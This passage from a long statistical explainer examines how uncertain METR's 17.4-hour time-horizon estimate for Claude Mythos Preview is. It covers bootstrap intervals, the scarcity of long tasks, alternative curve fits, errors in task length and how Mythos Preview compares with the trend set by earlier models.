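METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. To gauge this, METR imitates new suites by drawing at random from its existing 228 tasks, since it can't write a second suite of similar ones. This method is called the *bootstrap*.

### Redrawing the suite

METR resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, as Kwa and colleagues describe. It picks a family at random from the 80 or so in the suite, puts it back, and picks again until it has as many families as it started with. Some families come up two or three times, and any given family is missing from about 37% of the resampled suites. METR draws tasks and attempts in the same way, which produces a suite of roughly the original size with a different mix of tasks.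 It then recalculates the family weights, fits the curve again and records the new time horizon.

In the original study, METR repeated this procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Mythos Preview's time horizon therefore fell below 8.5 hours in about one in 40 redrawn suites, and above 55 hours in about as many. METR runs a separate bootstrap for each model. It says a full run of its analysis involves some 300,000 curve fits, most of them for confidence intervals.

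Runs on the same task tend to end the same way, and so do runs on similar tasks, so METR keeps related results together by drawing whole task families and tasks. Treating all of the more than 1,300 runs (six on each of 228 tasks) as separate evidence would count the same evidence several times and make the interval too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that all runs are independent "certainly wrong", although they add that the fitted curve may still be right.

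Most of the interval's width probably comes from the choice of tasks. Redrawing the attempts changes nothing on the many tasks that the model always passes or always fails. METR also considers the selection of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results. If METR ran the early version of Mythos Preview on the same 228 tasks again, the new estimate would probably be much closer to 17.4 hours than the interval suggests, because the interval describes what might happen with a different set of tasks of the same general kind.

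### Why the upper end is further away

The lower end of the interval is about half the 17.4-hour estimate, but the upper end is 3.2 times it. If the interval extended by the same factor in both directions, it would end at about 36 hours instead of 55.

METR's intervals have become more lopsided as models have approached the end of the suite:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
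|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The first three rows come from METR's January figures for TH1.1, which predate the March 2026 correction. The interval for Opus 4.6 is the one Lee found on METR's page in early April.

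The interval for o3 is almost even because the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than two hours. The suite also has many tasks shorter than Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, but hardly any longer ones. A time horizon below 8.5 hours would require the model to fail most tasks of nine hours or more and many shorter ones, and METR has enough tasks of those lengths to make such a result rare. Very high estimates are harder to rule out because the longest task takes a person 30 hours, so there are no failures on 40-hour or 50-hour tasks to lower the curve. If a redrawn suite leaves out most of the long tasks that Mythos Preview failed, the fitted curve falls so slowly that it reaches 50% well beyond the longest task.

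METR's results for Opus 4.5 show how much long tasks can narrow the confidence interval. On the first suite, the upper end of the model's interval was 1,268 minutes, or 4.4 times the estimate. METR said it didn't think the model's ability was that high, but the suite had too few long tasks to rule it out. After METR added long tasks for TH1.1, the estimate rose by 11%, but the interval became 170 to 729 minutes, with an upper end only 2.3 times the estimate.

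### How few tasks decide the result

The suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so a model that goes from always failing one of them to always passing it raises its success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. With so few tasks, luck has a large effect on the result. A model with an even chance of being able to do each task would manage at least four of the five about 19% of the time, and at most one just as often.

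The confidence interval corresponds to a fairly modest range of success rates on a 16-hour task. With the slope of the fitted curve unchanged, Mythos Preview's chance of success would be 38% if its time horizon were 8.5 hours and 73% if it were 55 hours, compared with the estimate of 52%. The increase from 52% to 73% is about as large as the change from one more success among the five longest tasks.

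One task would not move the estimate all the way to 55 hours, because the curve also has to fit the results on the other 223 tasks. Still, METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

Redrawing the suite changes the number of long tasks as well as the mix of tasks. If METR drew 228 tasks one at a time, about one suite in eight would contain two or fewer draws from the five longest tasks, and about as many would contain eight or more. The number of long tasks varies at least as much when METR draws whole families, since any long tasks in the same family appear or disappear together.

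The many short tasks do little to narrow the interval because they are so easy that another success adds little information. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of its attempts on the 82 tasks that take a person up to four minutes, which make up more than a third of the suite. It passed 94% on tasks that take between 16 minutes and about an hour.

In a logistic model, a result's contribution to locating the curve is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This value is highest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing the task. At a 98% chance, it is about 0.02, so about 13 such tasks contribute as much as one task near the time horizon. By this measure, the 82 short tasks contribute as much as about six tasks near the time horizon, or no more than about three after METR reduces the weight of the large SWAA families.

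Unexpected failures on short tasks can still shift the estimate, as they did for Opus 4.6, but passing short tasks can't replace evidence from long ones. METR found that leaving out all 66 of the short SWAA tasks changes time horizons by less than 10%.

Adding more long tasks would narrow the interval, but slowly. Halving this kind of error generally takes four times as much independent evidence, which would mean about 120 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 31. Many would also have to be longer than any task in the current suite. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to spend weeks on one.

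### The subject of a few tasks can matter

When only a few tasks have a given length, their subjects can matter as much as their difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example from the first suite, which had only 14 tasks that take a person one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of its attempts on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its time horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the curve below its results on shorter tasks.

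There were only six tasks in that range, and most were cybersecurity contests in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in hacking because of the potential for misuse. This is a guess, but whatever the reason, a model that is weak in one subject can get a much lower time horizon if that subject dominates a range with few tasks. The essay adds that a company could raise a model's score, perhaps unintentionally, by training it on the kinds of tasks in that range.

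Mythos Preview might benefit from the same effect. It is exceptionally good at cybersecurity, so if a few of the longest tasks in the suite are security tasks, its time horizon would be higher than it would be with a more even mix of subjects.

Opus 4.6 benefited from a strength in another subject. It is particularly good at making a program or model perform as well as possible, which RE-Bench rewards. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts on four of the five eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt on three of these and 86% on the fourth. When METR removed the suite's 34 public tasks, including all of RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores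 are genuine.

### Why the interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6

Mythos Preview's confidence interval lies entirely within the interval for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview has a longer time horizon. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end for Mythos Preview and about 13 times for Opus 4.6.

METR has not explained the difference, but the most likely reason is that Mythos Preview's curve is steeper, with a slope of about 0.80 compared with 0.60 for Opus 4.6. The same change in success rate moves the time horizon further on a shallower curve. If a redrawn suite raised each model's chance of success at its original time horizon from 50% to 60%, the new time horizon would be about 1.7 times as long for Mythos Preview and almost twice as long for Opus 4.6.

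A rough calculation suggests that the slope could account for nearly all of the difference. If Mythos Preview kept its uncertainty in success rates but had Opus 4.6's slope, the upper end of its interval would be about 12 times the lower end, close to the ratio of 13 that METR found for Opus 4.6. The calculation treats the slope as fixed, though METR estimates it again for every redrawn suite.

Changes in the slope may have further widened the interval for Opus 4.6. That model failed a few very easy tasks, and when a redrawn suite includes those tasks several times, the fitted curve is especially shallow and reaches 50% at an extreme length. Mythos Preview probably had fewer such failures, since its curve is steeper. If so, its narrower interval reflects more consistent results on short and medium tasks, and doesn't mean that METR had better evidence about very long ones.

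METR may still be able to tell Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 apart even though their intervals overlap. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a suite with unusually easy tasks would raise the estimates for all models. In their data, the models' results across tasks had an average correlation of about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. A different selection of tasks that gave Mythos Preview only nine hours would therefore probably give Opus 4.6 a low figure too. METR says this makes comparisons between models a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

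### Why METR reports "at least 16 hours"

METR's reporting limit is the point beyond which METR has too few tasks to check the curve against. The suite has 26 tasks that take between eight and 16 hours but only five that take longer, and the curve soon extends past the longest task.

The limit doesn't come from the bootstrap, and METR's announcement doesn't include the share of redrawn suites that gave less than 16 hours. If the results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that share was probably between 25% and 40%. The lower end of the interval, 8.5 hours, is a cautious minimum, since about 97.5% of the redrawn suites gave a higher figure.

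### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap only resamples the results METR already has, so an error that affects every redrawn suite in the same way doesn't widen the interval. For example, if METR lists a 10-hour task as taking 20 hours, it counts as 20 hours in every redrawn suite that includes it. METR acknowledges that its statistical model doesn't account for uncertainty in task lengths.

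METR also fits the same type of curve each time, which narrows the interval because results on short tasks help determine where the curve crosses 50%. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot* tried a method that uses only tasks close to each length and doesn't assume an overall shape. The trend across models was similar, but the intervals were somewhat wider. The next section covers how much other curves and corrected task lengths could change the estimate itself.

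The decisions METR made before fitting the curve also stay fixed, including its scaffold, its token limit and its rulings on which runs involved cheating. The model version is fixed too, so the interval doesn't cover the later version that Anthropic's partners received.

Finally, redrawing can't add a kind of task that the suite doesn't contain. For example, METR notes that most projects lasting months involve working with other people, but none of the 228 tasks does. A suite that included such work could give Mythos Preview a time horizon outside the range of 8.5 to 55 hours, even if METR calculated that range correctly.

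## How much would the estimate move under a different analysis?

METR's confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about the method of analysis. In March 2026, METR tested how much other reasonable methods would change its time horizons. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate depended most on METR's assumptions because it was then the longest 50% time horizon on the chart. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models, and many raised the 80% time horizons. METR did this work before it published the Mythos Preview estimate, so applying the results to that model is an inference. Other analysts have since reworked the same data, and one of their corrections would raise time horizons.

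### Other curves

The logistic curve fits worst on easy tasks, where it predicts almost no failures for a strong model. According to METR, a 90% success rate where the curve predicts 99.9% can flatten the whole curve. For Opus 4.6, failures on tasks under 15 minutes added about three hours to the 50% time horizon.

METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. One multiplies every prediction by 0.995, so even a trivial task has a one in 200 chance of failure. METR based that number loosely on research into how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. Others use a curve that approaches 100% more slowly, or penalise confident mistakes less. The simplest averages a model's success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length, without using a formula.

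Across the methods METR considers reasonable, the highest 50% time horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% time horizon was about twice the lowest. Estimates for most other models varied less. The largest reduction in a recent model's 50% time horizon was about 35%.

To compare the curves, METR used *cross-validation*. It left out one task family, fitted the curve to a model's results on all the others, and checked how well the curve predicted the model's results on the family left out. It repeated this for every family and every model. A method that only fits the quirks of particular tasks will predict the left-out results poorly.

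The best predictions came from a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. METR arrived at this method after correcting a regularization mistake that had pulled every slope towards zero without justification. Pulling the slopes towards their average might be justified, so METR tried that and found that predictions improved as the pull got stronger, until all models had the same slope. Fitting a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

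METR's published results imply that the shared slope lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4. Prediction accuracy on the left-out tasks is a reason to prefer the shared slope, but it gives little basis for choosing between METR's standard curve and several others that predicted those tasks about as well.

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) argues for isotonic regression, which assumes only that a model's success rate never rises as tasks get longer. The fitted curve descends in steps. On 18 models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its error on unseen data was 8% lower than the logistic curve's by one common measure. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 3.7 hours, compared with METR's corrected figure of 4.9 hours.

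METR also tried isotonic regression and did not list it among the methods that did well. One possible reason is that METR left out whole families of tasks, which prevents a flexible method from learning about a task from near-copies of it. Flexible methods can also fail to give a time horizon. If a model still passes more than half of its attempts on the longest tasks, the step-shaped curve from isotonic regression never falls to 50%. A smooth local curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6 sometimes failed in this way when METR added random errors to the task lengths. This failure would be more likely for Mythos Preview, because its logistic curve is still near 40% at 30 hours.

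### The October 2026 re-analysis

All of METR's logistic fits assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 AI models and all 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which could bend to fit the data but never turn downwards. METR had said in January that some kind of spline would be better than its formula, which it had kept partly because it was easy to understand. When METR tried splines in March, it fitted a separate one for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian used a single spline for all the models, which they think is probably why theirs worked better.

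The alternative analysis has two versions. The simpler one only adds the spline. The fuller one also lets each task be harder or easier than average for its length, and accounts for similar results within a task family and across repeated runs on the same task. When one AI model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

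The spline is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian compared their versions with the shared-slope curve on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, using task families left out of the fit. Both versions did better on all 12. The shared-slope curve did better than METR's standard method on 11 of the 12, which supports METR's own finding in March.

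These improvements matter little for Mythos Preview. They mostly affect GPT-4-era models with time horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The paper graphs its new time horizons without giving a number for Mythos Preview, but the three fitted curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. A flat stretch that ends at 30 minutes has little effect on where a curve crosses 50% if the crossing is at many hours.

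The agreement between the curves supports METR's formula, but not its task lengths, which Nguyen and Fithian took as given. It also isn't evidence about tasks longer than those in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, and that a straight-line model would not reveal the change. Much of the Mythos interval, the part from 30 to 55 hours, is in that range. If 50-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than 20-hour tasks, a small improvement in a model could add dozens of hours to its time horizon.

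Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each AI model. After rescaling, the leading models' scores were almost identical to METR's published time horizons, and closer to them than the new time horizons were. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may be measuring general ability on the suite rather than a length of time in the strict sense.

### Leaving out the public tasks

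Anyone can look up 34 of the suite's tasks and their solutions: one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. METR asks AI companies not to train on them but cannot enforce this. An analyst could reasonably leave these tasks out of the estimate.

For most models, METR found that this changes the 50% time horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, nearly all of it due to RE-Bench. Outside RE-Bench, METR found only one public task on which Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor. The task involves finding the formula behind a set of data, and the success rate rose from 0% to 83%.

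Opus 4.6's RE-Bench scores are probably genuine. Anthropic assured METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR ran its own simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on similar optimisation tasks that Anthropic reported separately.

Leaving out the public tasks is therefore a doubtful correction, and it also removes RE-Bench, which has some of the best human data of any long tasks in the suite. METR probably estimated the lengths of all the remaining tasks of eight hours or more. Still, if Mythos Preview also passed nearly every attempt on RE-Bench, which seems likely for a stronger model from the same company, its time horizon would fall without those tasks too.

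### Random errors in task length

Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks, or about 66 of 228, as having no usable human timing, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that 96 of the 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks have lengths from human baselines, leaving 66 that do not, which matches their count.

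METR expects that it has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks. If a task that takes five hours is listed at 20, a model that passes it gets credit for a 20-hour success. Errors in task length also flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length, because tasks listed at the same length are then a mixture of shorter, easier ones and longer, harder ones. Both effects raise the estimated 50% time horizon of a model whose horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

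METR tried two ways to judge the size of the problem. The simpler one treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by 10% to 15%. Some stayed above eight hours, which suggests that a few wildly overestimated tasks were not responsible for the high figures. However, the cap doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed as six hours.

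The other method was *simulation and extrapolation*, or SIMEX. Because METR can't remove the errors from its task lengths, it added more to measure their effect on the time horizon. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors, scaled to the errors it had already measured in its baselines and estimates, and fitted the curve again. It did this 200 times at each of several error levels. On average, Opus 4.6's time horizon rose as the errors grew, and METR extrapolated that trend back to zero error.

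With the standard curve, the result for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original estimate. This amounts to saying that doubling the existing amount of error would raise the time horizon by about 56% on average, so removing the error should reduce it by the same factor. METR repeated the calculation with other curves and with the private tasks alone:

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | All tasks, before correction | All tasks, after correction | Private tasks only, after correction |
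|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7h 4m | 5h 9m |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
| Weibull, a curve from survival statistics | 11.2 hours | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

The figures before correction are calculated from METR's percentage changes. The curves differ by several hours before the correction but by only about one hour after it. The shared-slope estimate hardly changes, because errors in task length can't flatten a slope that all the models share. So the shallow slope of Opus 4.6's own curve is partly due to errors in task length, and subtracting 30% for the slope and another 36% for the errors would count that part twice.

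Overall, METR concludes that errors in task length could account for 25% to 40% of Opus 4.6's time horizon under the standard curve. It warns against relying on these numbers because the method extends an uncertain trend into a range where there is no data. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the data already contains, the effect ranged from none to an increase of 150%. It says it can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

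### Human attempts that failed

The human times contain systematic errors as well as random ones. METR leaves out failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. The speed bonus METR offered its baseliners may have the same effect. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, METR describes the pay scheme as pushing its measurements towards a lower bound on the time people need.

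In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to account for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the uncertainty in task lengths that METR had only estimated. Counting failed attempts raised AI models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. If Mythos Preview's interval widened by that much on a logarithmic scale, it would run from about 7.7 to 65 hours.

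ErnestScribbler also considered an error that affects all the human times in the same direction. Experts differ a good deal in speed, and METR's may have been unusually fast or slow as a group. If the group's times were off by as much as individual experts typically differ from one another, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. This calculation is not evidence that METR's data contains such an error.

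METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger experts. That would make those tasks look too short compared with the easier ones, and correcting their lengths would raise the time horizons of recent models most. This possible bias remains untested because METR hasn't shared the necessary data, which ErnestScribbler has requested.

The doubling time depends much less on the choice of analysis than any single model's time horizon does. None of the corrections that ErnestScribbler could test changed the doubling time by 10% or more. Gulyas got 130 days with isotonic regression, compared with 121 days with the logistic curve.

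### The Bayesian re-analysis and the 80% figure

The largest disagreement concerns the 80% time horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a Bayesian model, which starts from rough assumptions and updates them with the data. The model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as does the fuller version that Nguyen and Fithian later built. Moss found that a task moderately harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI model as a typical task almost five times as long.

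Moss concluded from this that METR's 80% time horizons are roughly ten times too long. A model might have an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, but a lower chance of completing a random task of that length, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Moss thinks it is more useful for "80%" to refer to the random task, and so estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at less than a minute, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

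A METR researcher replied that METR's curve is already closer to the random-pick definition, because METR fits it to the results on all tasks of each length, easy and hard. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR had used the average-difficulty definition, but was not convinced that METR's method gives the right answer for a random pick. Alexander Barry, the statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model using the same definition as Moss. His 80% time horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

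Korenblit, a data science student, extended Moss's model in July 2026 to allow for errors in the human completion times. Assuming larger errors in the estimated task lengths made little difference to the results. The test only compared different sizes of error, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding that removing the errors entirely might matter.

The two definitions agree at 50%, so this dispute doesn't affect the headline figure for Mythos Preview. It does make the model's 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours look less certain. Moss's argument implies that 80% figures are far too high, while METR's own tests suggest that they are too low. Most of the alternative curves METR tried raised them, doubling them in some cases, and correcting for errors in task length might add another 20%.

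### What carries over to Mythos Preview

METR's results for Opus 4.6 don't carry over directly to Mythos Preview, because the two fitted curves have different slopes. The shared-slope time horizons that METR gives for Opus 4.6 at 50% and 80% imply a common slope of about 0.84. Opus 4.6's own slope was about 0.60, so using the shared slope made its curve much steeper and reduced its time horizon by 30%. Mythos Preview's slope is already about 0.80, so the same change would probably reduce its time horizon by something like 5%. Failures on very easy tasks should also have inflated Mythos Preview's estimate less than Opus 4.6's.

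The effect of errors in task length is harder to predict. Mythos Preview's time horizon is even closer than Opus 4.6's to the longest tasks in the suite, where nearly all the lengths are estimates, so the errors could matter more than they did for Opus 4.6. But part of Opus 4.6's reduction came from its unusually shallow slope. With the slope held at the shared value, the reduction was only 6%.

The table below starts from the point estimate of 17.4 hours. For every change except the shared slope, it assumes that Mythos Preview's estimate would move by the same percentage as in the published tests.

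| Change to the analysis | Effect in the published test | Rough result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| One slope for all models | 30% lower for Opus 4.6 | 16.5 hours |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models | 15 to 16 hours |
| Random errors in task length removed | 25% to 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | 10 to 13 hours |
| Public tasks left out | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower, by an unknown amount |
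| Failed human attempts counted | 28% to 47% higher | 22 to 26 hours |
| All human times wrong in the same direction | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | 7.6 to 40 hours |

The upward correction for failed attempts is less certain for Mythos Preview than for weaker models, because the tasks that matter most for it mostly have estimated lengths, and leaving out failures can't have shortened those. If both corrections applied in full, they would nearly cancel out. Taking the middle of each range gives about 16 hours, but both numbers are so rough that the result could easily have been 12 or 20.

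The estimate falls below METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours only in the extreme case where all the human times are far too long. Similarly, METR found that reasonable changes in method generally kept the Opus 4.6 estimate within its interval. Most of these changes would also move both models' estimates in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. Using the shared slope would lower Opus 4.6's estimate to about 8.4 hours but Mythos Preview's only to around 16.5 hours, a wider gap than on METR's chart.

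## How far ahead of earlier models does the estimate put Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview's point estimate of 17.4 hours is 45% longer than that of Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader, and about three times that of the best model from any other company. It is close to what the previous two years' trend on METR's chart would imply for a model released in April 2026. Other tests suggest a bigger jump, but METR's suite had too few long tasks to confirm or rule that out.

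### The models on METR's chart

The table shows selected models from TH1.1. The figures up to Opus 4.6 come from *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), which reproduces METR's data as of 21 March. That paper's data has no intervals for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 because METR added them in April. All the figures include METR's 3 March correction.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
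|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 minutes | 4 to 12 minutes |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 minutes | 22 to 67 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.6 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3.4 hours | 1.9 to 6.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.7 hours |
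| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.2 to 14.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 5.8 hours | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 5.7 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 7 April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Anthropic's models set the last two records. METR's chart includes four models that OpenAI and Google released between December 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), and all four scored between 5.7 and 5.9 hours. GPT-5.4's figure comes from METR's standard scoring. Smith, writing for the news site gentic.news, notes that this scoring counts attempts to manipulate the evaluation code as failures.

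Only Anthropic's models are above six hours, which makes it harder to treat the top of the chart as a measure of general AI progress. If those models happen to suit METR's longest tasks, the record can rise without any improvement in other companies' models.

### The trend line and its doubling time

To get its trend line, METR takes the models that had the longest time horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of each time horizon against release date, and fits a straight line. A straight line on this graph means that time horizons double at regular intervals, and its slope gives the doubling time.

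In January 2026, METR reported that time horizons had doubled every 196 days for models released from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days for those released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024. At these rates, time horizons grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The 196-day figure depends partly on the old task suite, because METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the newer one, TH1.1.

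The choice of tasks affects the doubling time too. On the first suite, METR found doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. When it switched to TH1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because the GPT-4 models are at the start of the trend line and GPT-5 is near the end, these changes made the line steeper. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure.

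Adding Mythos Preview hardly changed the estimated growth rate of time horizons since 2023. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* reports METR's fitted doubling times as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall, based on a results file that runs to April 2026.

The 89-day doubling time is probably out of date because METR calculated it before the March correction, which narrowed the gap between weak and strong models. In Donahue's list, 12 models set a new record between May 2024 and February 2026. A trend line fitted to their corrected time horizons doubles about every 105 days.

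### Is Mythos Preview above the trend?

One way to measure Mythos Preview's lead is to fit a line to only the earlier record-setting models and extend it to 7 April 2026. The results below come from the corrected figures in Donahue's list.

| Models used for the line | Doubling time | Predicted time horizon on 7 April | Mythos Preview's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters since 2023 | 131 days | 9.4 hours | About 4 months |
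| Record-setters since 2024 | 105 days | 14.2 hours | About 1 month |

The trend line that starts in 2023 underestimates recent models. It includes GPT-4, and the record time horizon barely rose for a year after GPT-4's release, which makes the line too shallow for later models. Opus 4.6 was already well above it.

The line since 2024 fits much better, and Mythos Preview is only about 0.3 doublings above it. Models typically fall about a third of a doubling above or below this line. OpenAI's o3 was nearly 0.6 doublings above it in April 2025, and Opus 4.6 was also slightly further above it than Mythos Preview. Judged by its point estimate, Mythos Preview continued a fast trend.

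The confidence interval is wide enough that the model could be anywhere from about two and a half months behind the trend since 2024 (at 8.5 hours) to nearly seven months ahead of it (at 55 hours).

METR dates the model by its announcement on 7 April, although it tested a snapshot in March. Using the snapshot's date would slightly increase the model's lead, but the chart dates other models by their release too, and their developers presumably also had working versions some weeks earlier.

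### The step from Opus 4.6

The estimated time horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview, a factor of 1.45, or 0.54 doublings. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later. That is a rate of one doubling in about 113 days, close to the rate since 2024.

The result changes greatly across Mythos Preview's confidence interval, even if Opus 4.6 stays fixed at 12 hours:

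| Mythos Preview's time horizon | Change from Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 29% shorter | None, since the time horizon fell |
| 16 hours | 33% longer | 147 days |
| 17.4 hours | 45% longer | 113 days |
| 55 hours | 4.6 times as long | 28 days |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is even less certain, and it affects the gap between the two models just as much. Fitting the same slope to all models lowers Opus 4.6 to about 8.4 hours and Mythos Preview to about 16.5. The gap is then almost a doubling, at a rate of one every 63 days.

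The apparent pace also depends heavily on the starting model. Opus 4.6 had doubled GPT-5.2's time horizon in 56 days, so counting from GPT-5.2 to Mythos Preview gives one doubling about every 75 days, which looks like a marked acceleration. Lee wrote in early April, before METR published the Mythos Preview result, that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact. The new result doesn't settle the question, because Mythos Preview's time horizon is no easier to measure than Opus 4.6's.

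### Comparing models that took the same tasks

Mythos Preview's interval lies inside Opus 4.6's, but overlapping intervals don't settle whether two models differ when both attempted the same tasks.

METR (2026) calculates each interval separately, so the intervals don't reflect that a harder or easier set of tasks would move both estimates in the same direction.

Teachers face a similar problem when two students sit the same exam. Either student might have scored ten points higher or lower on a different exam. But if one did better on nearly every question, the teacher can be fairly sure which of them knows more.

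Statisticians deal with this by making a *paired comparison*. They take the difference between the two models' scores on each task, which largely cancels out the task's difficulty, and then check whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain.

METR used this method in January when it compared its old testing software, Vivaria, with its replacement, Inspect. On the first suite, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with Vivaria (interval 4.2 to 18.1 minutes) and 6.0 minutes with Inspect (interval 2.8 to 12.4 minutes). The intervals overlapped for most of their length, but the paired test still found a statistically significant difference in GPT-4o's scores. It also found one for o3, whose intervals overlapped even more.

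Two models' intervals can also overlap when few users would dispute that the models differ. GPT-4's interval runs from 2 to 8 minutes, and the interval for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, runs from 5 to 23 minutes. METR staff argue that the differences between models are generally significant despite the wide intervals.

That may be true in general, but it is less certain for the 50% time horizons of these two models. METR's page gives no paired test for them, but we can make a rough calculation by treating each interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, the chance that Mythos Preview has the longer time horizon would be about 68%. If the errors were correlated at 0.73, the average correlation that Kwa and colleagues found between models' results across tasks, the chance would be about 80%. The true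 correlation between the errors could be higher, but the chance would reach 95% only if the correlation were above 0.95.

The published estimate of the 50% time horizon is longer for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't prove that its true horizon is longer. A paired test on all the task scores could show much more clearly whether Mythos Preview is the better model on this suite, though that is a slightly different question.

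### A clearer gain on shorter tasks

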